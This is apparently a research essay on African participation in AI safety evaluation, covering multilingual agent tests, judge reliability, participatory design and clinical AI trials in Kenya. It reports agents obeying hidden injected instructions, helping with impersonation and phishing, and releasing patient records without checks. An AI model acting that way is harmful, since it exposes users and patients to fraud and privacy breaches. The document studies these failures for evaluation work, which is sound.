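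But the totals combine two differences that partly cancel out. Both agents refused openly harmful requests less often in Swahili than in English, by 16 points for Model A and 20 for Model B. Chance would not usually produce a drop this large, and it fits the earlier evidence that refusals learned mostly in English carry over imperfectly to other languages. With hidden instructions, both agents appeared safer in Swahili than in English.

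The Canadian team saw something similar in Farsi. It suspected that the cause was poor understanding rather than caution, because the agents also often failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it, and the same may be true of Swahili.

The graders could also explain some of the difference. In Swahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks that contained a hidden instruction and Model B passed none. On the same 13 tasks in English, the Japanese team passed Model A on four and Model B on two. All-or-nothing scores like these may mean that the Kenyan graders read the passing rule differently, for instance when scoring an agent that neither obeyed the instruction nor finished the job. The comparison on openly harmful requests has the same weakness, because different people graded the two languages, but the passing rule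 there was simpler.

The Kenyan team noted that many information-leak tasks failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file, so the 35% overall pass rate in Swahili doesn't mean that the agents did something dangerous in the other 65% of cases. Seah and colleagues had also deliberately given the agents few guardrails, to see how the models behaved without them, so a company's finished product might be safer.

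The agents wrote better Swahili than the chatbots in the second exercise. The Kenyan team could understand every answer and found invented content in only 1 or 2% of cases. Model A always replied in Swahili, but Model B did so only 74% of the time and often switched to English while reasoning or using tools.

Models that handled Swahili well could still show poor judgement. Model B was especially willing to help with impersonation and phishing. Model A, the safer of the two, gave out patient records when a user said they were for "research purposes", without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. The Kenyan team wanted models to follow regional privacy standards more closely. A hospital almost anywhere would forbid releasing records this way, so the example doesn't really depend on those standards, but finding it required someone to read through the agent's steps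 in Swahili.

### When the judges were worse than no judge

Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' work. Averaged over all the languages, Model C's verdicts differed from the human graders' in about 23% of cases and Model D's in about 28%, according to UK AISI. In Swahili the rates were 37.7% and 41.6%, and only Telugu and Hindi had similarly high disagreement. Both judges disagreed with the Kenyan graders more on information leaks (45.2%) than on fraud (30.1% for Model C and 37.9% for Model D).

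Judges C and D did worst on Model B. Judge D disagreed with the Kenyan graders on 41 of Model B's 77 fraud tasks (53.2%), and Judge C on 31 (40.3%). The graders passed Model B on only 12 of those tasks, so assuming that it had failed every one would have produced just 12 disagreements, fewer than either judge had.

The Kenyan team traced much of the disagreement to cases where Model B asked for more information when it should have refused. For example, a user might ask the agent to impersonate a bank, and the agent would ask which customers to contact. Under the exercise's rules this usually counted as a failure because the agent had begun to help, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. Clearer instructions might fix that part of the problem in any language. The team also recommended training the judges on Swahili and hiring more graders who are fluent in it.

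Disagreement in Swahili had been no more than 5% in the second exercise. The later figure was about eight times higher, but this doesn't mean the judges had become that much worse, because nearly everything else had changed too. The judges were different models, and an agent's long series of steps is harder to grade than a single answer. The main sheet also no longer showed graders the verdicts. The later figure is probably closer to what evaluators should expect when judging agents, while the earlier one may have understated disagreement even for chatbots.

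The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

### Since July 2025

The network doesn't appear to have run a fourth joint exercise. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese institute's annual report, covers the network's meetings up to February 2026 and lists no exercise after the third. UK AISI's account of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), doesn't mention one either.

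Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) describes a test by the two countries' institutes of whether agents leak data during ordinary office work. Singapore also held a contest in 2026 in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Kenya took no part in the test with Korea and was outside the region covered by the contest.

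The members have turned to writing guidance as a group. In February 2026 they agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this among eight points of agreement. The results in Swahili and several other languages support it.

The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, as the Kenyan graders had done. But it doesn't cover safeguard tests, agent tests or how to write an evaluation, which made up most of Kenya's work in the joint exercises. At the Seoul meeting, members planned further guidance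 with particular attention to agents.

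## What separates meaningful participation from translation and annotation?

In the joint exercises, Kenya's team graded answers and eventually wrote ten tasks, while Singapore ran the tests and supplied the grading guide. Whether that was meaningful participation depends on which decisions the Kenyan team helped make.

### From city planning to machine learning

In the 1960s, American officials invited poor residents to take part in federal programmes to rebuild their neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks these efforts on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the outcome. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or "cure" them. On the middle three, informing, consultation and placation, residents may hear about a plan, comment on it or sit on an advisory board, but officials still decide. In a partnership,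 residents can bargain with officials. With delegated power or citizen control, they hold most of the votes or manage the programme themselves.

Having a job on the programme doesn't show which rung someone is on because, as Arnstein points out, officials can hire poor residents at any rung, sometimes for their skills and sometimes to keep them quiet. By the same reasoning, a well-paid annotator with no say over the test is still near the bottom of the ladder.

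Consultation can improve a plan even when officials keep the final say. Planners in Denver thought residents who used overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their pay cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. But people can only ask for things they know about. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, and Arnstein thought they might have answered differently had they known free health insurance was an option. A survey on AI risks could go wrong in the same way if nobody tells respondents what the models can do.

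*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of participation in AI. People participate through work when they label images or moderate content, often without credit and sometimes without knowing they are helping to build an AI system. They participate through consultation when a company invites them to a short workshop. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation takes credit for involving people without giving them real influence. They partly blame the economics of software, because companies profit by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, whereas proper consultation must start again in each place.

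*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped to sort ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures. It criticizes researchers for often leaving such workers out of their publications. It also describes how the British Empire ruled through local chiefs and used their participation to claim legitimacy. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this criticism also comes from inside the industry.

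Birhane and colleagues also describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand kept control of recordings of their language. In 2018 the speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours in ten days, then refused to let companies have the recordings. They wanted any resulting technology to benefit Māori people directly and Māori developers to build it. Annotators who hand over their work and their rights to it can't refuse companies in this way.

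### Translators who became authors, and labellers who didn't

Masakhane, an online community for African-language research, shows how speakers can take on more than annotation. Only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at the five main language-technology conferences in 2018 were African, according to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020). Masakhane required no qualifications and let people change roles, so someone who joined because she wanted school materials in her own language could learn to train a translation model. Members voted on meeting agendas, and experienced researchers from other countries acted as mentors.

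Within a year the community had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them chose the language pairs they cared about most and contributed 46 translation benchmarks, including models from English into 39 African languages. The resulting paper lists nearly 50 authors, with a symbol for the whole community first. More than ten participants went on to publish their own work.

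The speakers also found a flaw in the tests. Most of the models had been trained on religious texts and scored well on similar texts. Eleven volunteers then spent ten days correcting 707 translations of other material across nine languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Igbo score fell from 35 on religious text to 12 on a COVID-19 survey, partly because the training data mixed dialects while the evaluator had to pick one. Yoruba scored far higher on the survey than on the religious text, so a developer relying on the original scores would have overestimated performance in Igbo and underestimated it in Yoruba.

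The volunteers received credit and had a large say in the research, but they were not paid. They also depended on free computing from Google, and Birhane and colleagues worry that companies with more data and computing power could profit most from what the community gave away.

Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI had almost the reverse arrangement. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing company. About three dozen workers in Kenya read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that its fee also covered management and other costs. Workers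 told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama said it was 70. The four he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

These workers helped build a safeguard used worldwide. They were employees carrying out a contract, with no say in what OpenAI counted as harmful or how it used their labels. Higher wages and better counselling would have made the work fairer without giving them that say. Better pay and more control are separate demands, and a project can meet either without meeting the other.

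Authorship doesn't guarantee control either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a Spanish-led test of an AI model on pregnancy scans from 120 patients in five African countries. Ten people from African institutions appear as co-authors, but only for collecting images. The team in Spain designed the model and did all the analysis. This work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware can't explain how the tasks were divided.

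### Six decisions

Adan and colleagues separate authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. They also distinguish setting a test's rules from adding content under someone else's rules. Applying these distinctions to a project means asking who decides which risks to test, what the tasks contain, who runs the model, how to judge the answers, who owns and publishes the results, and whether the results affect the model's release.

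The table shows how far African participants shared in each decision. "Not shown" means that the public record doesn't settle the matter.

| Decision | Kenya, second joint exercise | Kenya, third joint exercise | Entrants, GSMA and Zindi challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Partly: members discussed the categories | Not shown | Partly: entrants chose from the organisers' list |
| What the tasks say | No: prompts came from existing sets | Partly: Kenya wrote 10 of 158 tasks | Yes: entrants wrote the prompts |
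| Who runs the model | Not shown: no Kenyan runs on record | Not shown: no Kenyan runs on record | Yes: entrants ran the models and organisers retested |
| How to judge answers | Partly: Kenya graded under Singapore's guide | Partly: Kenya graded under Singapore's guide | Mostly no: entrants labelled failures, but the organisers' AI judges scored them |
| Who owns and publishes results | Partly: joint authorship, but no separate rights shown | Partly: joint authorship, but no separate rights shown | Partly: open licence, but organisers published |
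| Whether results affect release | Not shown: both models were already public | Not shown | Not shown: the listed targets were already public |

Kenya gained influence over the tasks between the two exercises, but there is no record that it gained any over the models. Adan and colleagues found that four members without a leading role contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and Kenya is the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Canada has no record of running one in any exercise either. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in languages.

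The members also had some say over the grading rules. Vij and colleagues report that discussions in the second exercise led to a new "not applicable" category for answers that graders couldn't sensibly pass or fail. Kenya was among the participants, though Vij and colleagues don't say who proposed the change.

Adan and colleagues observe that the automatic judges in the third exercise did worst on the languages of participants with the least authority. They don't claim that one caused the other, and the Hindi results are a reason for caution. Singapore prepared the Hindi version and led the fraud and information-leak tests, but the judges were unreliable in Hindi too. Giving Kenya more authority might have revealed the problem sooner, but it wouldn't by itself have produced a judge that was reliable in Swahili.

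The contest gave entrants more freedom to write and run tests but less say over the verdicts. Its $5,000 in prizes came to only about $1.19 for each of the 4,216 published tests. Even if all five winning teams had the maximum of four members, 287 of the 307 contributors received no prize money. Entrants volunteered and may have valued the practice or the publicity, so the prizes are not fully comparable to wages, but a contest is still a cheap way to get skilled work.

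Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) allows anyone to reuse the challenge data, even commercially, under a licence that requires credit and the same terms for adapted versions. The top three must also assign the copyright in their "winning solution code" to Zindi. This looks like a standard rule for data-science contests, and it isn't clear how it applies to a set of prompts.

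Few evaluators anywhere control all six decisions, so requiring all six would be too strict. A reasonable minimum is a share in choosing the risks and setting the grading rules, plus the right to rerun the tests and publish a disagreement. Evaluators won't find a danger they don't test for, and a participant who can't rerun a test has little way to challenge its result. Translation and annotation alone don't meet this standard, however skilled the work. The public record doesn't show that Kenya met it in either exercise.

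Adan and colleagues go further and propose that every participant lead testing for at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. This could have made the third exercise unwieldy, as it had nine participants and two main strands. Members could instead take turns leading from one exercise to the next.

### Expertise and origin

One objection is that good evaluation requires expertise, and a person's birthplace doesn't supply it. A virologist from any country can judge advice about a pathogen better than a Kenyan economist can. The GSMA and Zindi contest was open to people of any nationality, and that didn't make its tests worse.

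This is right about individual tasks, but local knowledge is also a form of expertise, as the Denver planners learned. Knowing which Igbo dialect a patient speaks is one example. Masakhane paired speakers with trained researchers, which suits evaluation better than relying on either group alone.

The argument from expertise also leaves out accountability. A company could hire excellent Hausa speakers, learn everything it needed from them and still decide alone how much risk Nigerians should bear. Hiring is enough if the only aim is a more accurate test, but if people should also have a say in the risks they face, someone accountable to them has to share in the decisions.

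### Who speaks for 54 countries?

A handful of Kenyan evaluators can't represent Africa's 54 countries. Arnstein saw the same problem on American boards, where officials picked a few "worthy" poor people who answered to no one in their community. Birhane and colleagues add that the people left out are usually the worst off, including those who can't read well or have no time to attend.

African experts also disagree about which risks matter most. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) recounts a February 2026 panel at which Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that the real existential threats to Africa are immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and human agency. Ireri and colleagues would spend scarce evaluation money on assessing the risk of sudden disasters that kill thousands. Asking the public wouldn't easily settle the disagreement. At the same panel, Mark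 Gaffley, who works at an AI governance centre, presented a survey in which 75% of South Africans knew very little about AI. He thought people might not yet be able to define what they want from it.

An evaluator doesn't need a mandate from 54 countries to report that a model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, because other people can check the finding and its truth doesn't depend on who reports it. Nobody expects Britain's institute to speak for Europe before it publishes a test result. A mandate matters when someone decides which risks a population should accept, and Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by companies can't replace democratic institutions for such decisions. Kenyan evaluators can therefore supply evidence to other African governments, but they shouldn't present their own priorities as Africa's.

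### Influence over release

It may be unrealistic to expect any outsider to influence a model's release, since developers decide when that happens. None of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to a company's model before release, and the projects' evidence came too late to affect the decision.

Some outsiders have influence, as the US government did over the launch of GPT-5.6. Its request mattered because OpenAI is based in the United States. Kenya has no comparable leverage over a frontier developer, and better tests alone wouldn't give it any.

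African governments have more control over what their own hospitals and ministries buy. Thigo suggested that they write safety benchmarks and audits into purchasing rules, since the companies want African customers. A health ministry could refuse to put a model in its clinics until it passed a test in the languages patients speak. The ministry could do this without the developer's permission, though it wouldn't stop a global release or keep people from using the model on their phones.

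## How would African evaluators design and run a test?

A health ministry testing a model before buying it has to start with a particular use and a way that use could go wrong. The $50 million clinic programme that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026 suggests a realistic example. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the partners hope to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. GeekWire lists the planned uses as patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe any safety tests.

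In this invented example, nurses in a network of 1,000 clinics type up each visit, and a model suggests a diagnosis, a treatment and whether to send the patient to hospital. The real programme may work differently. The evaluators want to know whether the model could contribute to thousands of deaths by mistaking the early signs of a dangerous infection for a milder illness.

### Four ways to model the threat

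Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of how a harm could arise and what might stop it. Ireri and colleagues describe four methods for building one, which differ in the data, money and expertise they need.

In reference class forecasting, the evaluator picks a group of similar past events, finds out what usually happened and adjusts for whatever is new about AI. This counters people's optimism about their own projects. It takes only desk research and public databases, so it suits teams with little money. For the clinics, the answer depends heavily on which events the evaluator picks. Earlier introductions of electronic checklists might suggest a small risk, while outbreaks that clinics recognised late might suggest a large one. Reporting only one of these estimates would hide the main source of uncertainty.

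Structured expert elicitation turns expert judgement into probabilities when there are few past cases to count. Each expert states how uncertain they are, and the organisers give more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers. Few people understand both language models and rural clinics, so Ireri and colleagues would divide the work. AI specialists, who can live anywhere, would estimate what the model can do and how often it will fail. Local doctors and public health officials would estimate the consequences, as would conflict analysts when the danger is violence.

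Suppose the AI specialists expect the model to miss between 10% and 50% of infections, and the doctors expect between 500 and 20,000 infected patients to visit the clinics before anyone notices an outbreak. The number of missed infections could then be from 50 to 10,000, a range too wide to support many conclusions. The doctors' estimates differ by a factor of 40 and the AI specialists' by a factor of five, so better information about outbreaks would narrow the range more than better information about the model.

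In scenario planning, the team describes several plausible futures and checks whether a planned response would work in each. Local residents can take part in workshops without an internet connection, and the method suits harms that reach people indirectly, such as through rumours on the radio. The clinic team might imagine an outbreak in an ordinary week, another during a long power cut, and a third just after the developer replaces the model. If the plan is for nurses to phone a doctor when in doubt, it could fail during the power cut because the phone masts may shut down. Scenario planning doesn't provide probabilities, and it works poorly for harm that builds up slowly.

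System-theoretic process analysis treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every part works as intended, because nobody was in a position to notice a problem and correct it. The analyst draws the loops through which people and machines control the process, looks for unsafe actions and asks why someone might take them. Ireri and colleagues recommend this method where the state is weak, because missing inspectors and slow institutions are gaps in control. The analysis takes a lot of work, and its results are limited by the analyst's knowledge of the system.

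A small team can combine these methods. Ireri and colleagues advise starting with cheap assessments and studying in depth only the risks that could cross the severity threshold. For the clinics, the team could start with a few days of desk research and a workshop with nurses, then do a control analysis if a large outbreak still looks dangerous.

### From the control loop to test tasks

The clinic's loop starts when a nurse examines a patient and types a note. The connection carries the note to a model on a distant server and brings back advice. The nurse then treats the patient, orders a test or refers the patient to hospital. The hospital makes its own diagnosis and should report it to the clinic. Analysts could easily overlook this report. Without it, if the advice was wrong, neither the nurse nor the people who run the model will find out, and the same mistake could continue for months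 in all 1,000 clinics.

For each action in the loop, the analyst considers what would happen if someone left it out, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time or stopped halfway. Each dangerous answer can become a task:

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Test task | Needs nurses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't advise referral | The clinic has no laboratory result | Delete the result from a case of the infection, then see whether the model asks for it or advises referral anyway | No |
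| The model misreads the note | The nurse mixes Kinyarwanda and English and uses local abbreviations | Give the model the same case in plain English and as a nurse would write it | No |
| The nurse acts on half the advice | The connection drops during the reply | Cut off the reply and have a clinician judge whether the remaining part is safe by itself | No |
| The advice arrives after the patient has left | Too many clinics send notes at once | Delay the reply in a mock consultation and see whether the nurse calls the patient back | Yes |
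| The nurse follows bad advice | The model has usually been right | Insert bad advice into a mock consultation with an actor as the patient | Yes |

Sometimes the analysis leads to a repair instead of a test. If a partial answer could be dangerous, for example, the software can wait until the answer is complete before showing it. Ireri and colleagues favour designs like this, which stay safe when no human is available to step in.

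Mistakes that models make in real use are another good source of tasks. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult into its patient records. The tool sends the clinician's notes to an OpenAI model and returns advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024. They found that the model had read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It had also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A tester working at sea level would be unlikely to think of a task based on that oxygen reading.

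Local health workers can write tasks in large numbers. In Kenya, 145 nurses from three counties produced 7,606 clinical scenarios for *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026). For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda over three weeks, and local nurses accepted 5,609 of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to build such a test, in a project that includes the Kenya Medical Association.

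The Kenyan and Rwandan teams excluded cases that lacked important information. This makes sense for comparing the quality of answers, but a severe-risk test needs some of those cases. A nurse without a laboratory can't fill in the missing information, and the most dangerous model may be one that answers confidently without it.

Evaluators can recreate the missing cases by editing complete ones. They might write eight versions of each case, in English or a Kinyarwanda-English mix, with or without the laboratory result, and with a full or interrupted reply. If the model fails only in the versions without the laboratory result, the missing result is the cause. In a simpler comparison, Rutunda and colleagues found that four models scored on average 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English on a five-point scale. Even with such a small average drop, a few answers could be dangerous.

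The evaluators should write the pass rule before they see any results. Otherwise graders may be tempted to excuse an answer because it is well written. For the case with no laboratory result, the model might pass if it asks for the test or advises referral, and fail if it reassures the nurse.

### What Inspect supplies

Inspect, a free software framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, saves evaluators from building their own testing software. Evaluators provide the cases, the steps for putting each case to the model and a way to score the answers. Inspect then runs the cases, records the answers and scores, and can repeat the test on another model. Ireri and colleagues value such tools because evaluators have to state their assumptions about the setting and can then vary them one at a time.

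The designer still has to do the hardest parts: obtaining Rwandan nurses' notes, writing a rule for deciding when medical advice is dangerous, writing the code that cuts off a reply, and finding clinicians to check the scores. If the designer forgets that connections fail, Inspect will still run the flawed test and produce a misleadingly reassuring score.

### How many cases are enough?

These figures are illustrative. Suppose each clinic handles 40 visits a day on 300 days a year. The network would have 12 million visits a year, or a million a month. If the model gives harmful advice in 0.1% of visits, there would be about 1,000 cases a month before nurses correct any.

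The evaluators can rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence if the model gets through 2,995 independent cases without a failure. By the formula used earlier for rare cues in prompts, a model that fails in 0.1% of visits has less than a 5% chance of doing so. If the model fails once, the evaluators need about 4,700 cases to support the same conclusion.

Grading mistakes raise the number of cases needed. If graders miss one harmful answer in five, the evaluators need about 3,750 cases with no recorded failures instead of 3,000. If graders also wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, 3,000 cases will produce about 30 false alarms, so a second clinician has to check every flagged answer.

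Even a large random sample of visits may miss the disaster the evaluators are worried about. Suppose the dangerous infection normally accounts for one visit in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 visits has only a 3% chance of including a single case. Now suppose an outbreak raises the infection's share to 2% of visits, or 20,000 a month. If the model mistakes half of these cases for a milder illness and nurses correct half of its mistakes, 5,000 patients a month go home with the wrong treatment. If a fifth of those patients die who would have survived without the model, it causes 1,000 deaths a month, and thousands within a few months.

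Evaluators need very few cases to find this flaw if they know which diseases to test. A model that misses half of all infections has less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row right. About 60 correct answers in a row would rule out an error rate of 5% for that disease. The evaluators should use a large random sample to measure everyday errors and add a few dozen cases for each of the diseases that worry them most. Each case has to describe a different patient, because 60 rewordings of one patient's story aren't 60 independent cases.

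The choice of diseases matters more than the sample size, and local doctors are well placed to choose them. They also have to estimate how many patients would have died without the model, because a tired nurse working alone can also miss infections.

### Penda Health's tests in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a test under local conditions that Penda ran with OpenAI in early 2025. Penda gave a new version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 Nairobi clinics. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they could then ignore it.

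The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Eight days later, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

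The test cases were real patients, so nobody had to write questions. Penda had a lot of control over the tool and the setting. Its clinical team decided what should trigger a red warning and wrote instructions for the model that reflected Kenyan guidelines. But OpenAI, the model's developer, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the results, 29 of whom were from Kenya.

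The ratings were also less certain than they appear from the headline figures. When pairs of physicians judged whether a visit contained an error, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' about as well as the physicians' matched each other's. But GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Relying on GPT-4.1 alone would have made the tool, which uses another OpenAI model, look considerably more useful.

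Some problems appeared only in working clinics. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its replies slowed so much that the advice often came too late. Penda's staff had missed this in earlier tests and found it by watching clinicians at work. They rewrote the software to bring the average reply time under three seconds. Clinicians also ignored many warnings at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. After coaching and feedback, the share fell to 20%.

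A later trial gave Kenyan experts more control over judging patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Six family physicians, all registered and experienced in Kenya, judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The Gates Foundation, OpenAI's partner in the clinic programme, funded the trial.

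Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, their estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found no serious harm attributable to the tool.

This is reassuring about everyday use, but it is weak evidence about severe risk. The researchers linked no deaths to the tool among the 4,693 patients they analysed in the group that had it. By the same arithmetic as before, that rules out only death rates above about 0.064%. A rate just below that would mean about 7,700 deaths a year across the imaginary network's 12 million visits. The real number could easily be zero, and the tool might even save lives, but a trial of this size is too small to distinguish these possibilities. Two independent academics, hired by the trial's sponsor to work out the sample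 size, estimated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

A larger trial of the same kind would still have left out most of the dangerous pathway. The researchers excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. The clinics were urban, belonged to one private company and already had regular audits. The trial also measured average results over three months without a deliberately created crisis, and no ethics committee would let researchers start an outbreak or cut off the electricity. Evaluators have to use simulated cases and mock consultations to test those conditions.

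The earlier review of 1,469 records gives a better idea of how often clinicians act on the model's errors. The physicians found that 99% of the model's answers followed local guidelines, yet 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice, about a third of it serious. Clinicians adopted 67 of these 115 answers at least in part, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Follow-up found no patients who came to harm as a result. The clinicians' own notes had raised safety concerns in 37% of cases before the model gave any advice, so a harmful answer didn't necessarily make care worse.

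Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases from the same version of the tool and found no unsafe answers, though one case lacked enough information to judge. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries. The tool may have changed after the audit, but more likely the two groups of graders had different standards. A ministry should therefore ask who graded a test as well as how many cases it included.

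### Realism against speed

Ireri and colleagues warn that a highly localised evaluation may be accurate but come too late to influence a decision, while a quick one may depend on poor substitutes for local conditions. The Kenyan studies illustrate both problems. The randomised trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then OpenAI had released several models newer than GPT-4o. The researchers describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

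Mwaniki and colleagues worked much faster once they had their scenarios, taking less than six weeks to collect answers from five models and have Kenyan physicians grade them. The models scored higher than Kenyan doctors in nine of 11 categories, including the likelihood and extent of harm. A ministry with only this result might have expected large benefits for patients, but the trial in working clinics didn't find them. The two studies used different models and comparisons, so they don't contradict each other. Good written answers don't guarantee better outcomes, because clinicians may ignore the advice and patients may not take their medicine.

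Journals also caused part of the delay. Mwaniki and colleagues finished grading in August 2025 and published almost 11 months later. Evaluators working for a health ministry could give it the results straight away and publish afterwards.

Penda's "shadow mode" is a compromise in which the model reads real notes during live visits and the software records its advice without showing it to the clinician. Bad advice can't hurt anyone, and the notes contain the abbreviations and gaps that test writers tend to leave out. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so it could collect 3,000 cases in about three days, though physicians would need much longer to grade them. Shadow mode can't show whether nurses would follow the advice, so evaluators would still need mock consultations and, eventually, a trial.

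For the 1,000 clinics, the evaluators could test every new version of the model on a fixed set of cases covering the most dangerous diseases. A few weeks in shadow mode would then show whether those cases still resembled real visits. They could save the slow studies with nurses for a new kind of use or a major change in how the tool gives advice. This schedule works only if the evaluators know when the model changes, so the ministry's contract should require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

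## What keeps African evaluators from testing frontier models?

Developers decide who may test a frontier model before release, and no African body appears to have that permission. A health ministry can demand notice of changes to a tool it is buying, but it has no similar leverage over a developer preparing a new frontier model. Once a model is public, running tests on it costs less than published estimates suggest, but trained people and local data are harder to get.

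### Who may test a model before release

The US government has the widest known access. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with three developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Other bodies have narrower arrangements, and the two African governments in the table have agreements of a different kind:

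| Body | Developers | What the arrangement covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Tests before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed; classified testing |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Several, including Google | Tests before release under voluntary agreements |
| Japan's institute | Anthropic | Early access and technical information |
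| Australia's institute | Anthropic | Joint safety and security evaluations |
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI | Evaluations of particular models |
| Government of Kenya | Anthropic | Cooperation on skills, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation |
| Government of Rwanda | Anthropic | Use of AI in health, education and public services |

Kenya signed a responsible AI declaration with Anthropic on 22 September 2026. The declaration aims to strengthen the country's capacity to take part in evaluation, according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*. It goes further on evaluation than Rwanda's three-year agreement, which Anthropic presents as a way to bring AI into public services. But the Kenyan declaration came with no funding, computing time, tools or timetable, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026).

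Australia's agreement is more specific. Anthropic promises to share findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia's institute, and compares the arrangement to those with the American, British and Japanese institutes. But in the text published by the Australian Government, the parties only "intend to cooperate", which is weaker than a right to test.

Independent testers also work on the developer's terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had worked with the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave outside testers early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. For GPT-5, they could also get a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute recorded later in 2025 that the testers worked under non-disclosure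 agreements and that OpenAI could review and redact their reports on the pre-release tests. After the launch, they could publish tests of the public model without asking OpenAI.

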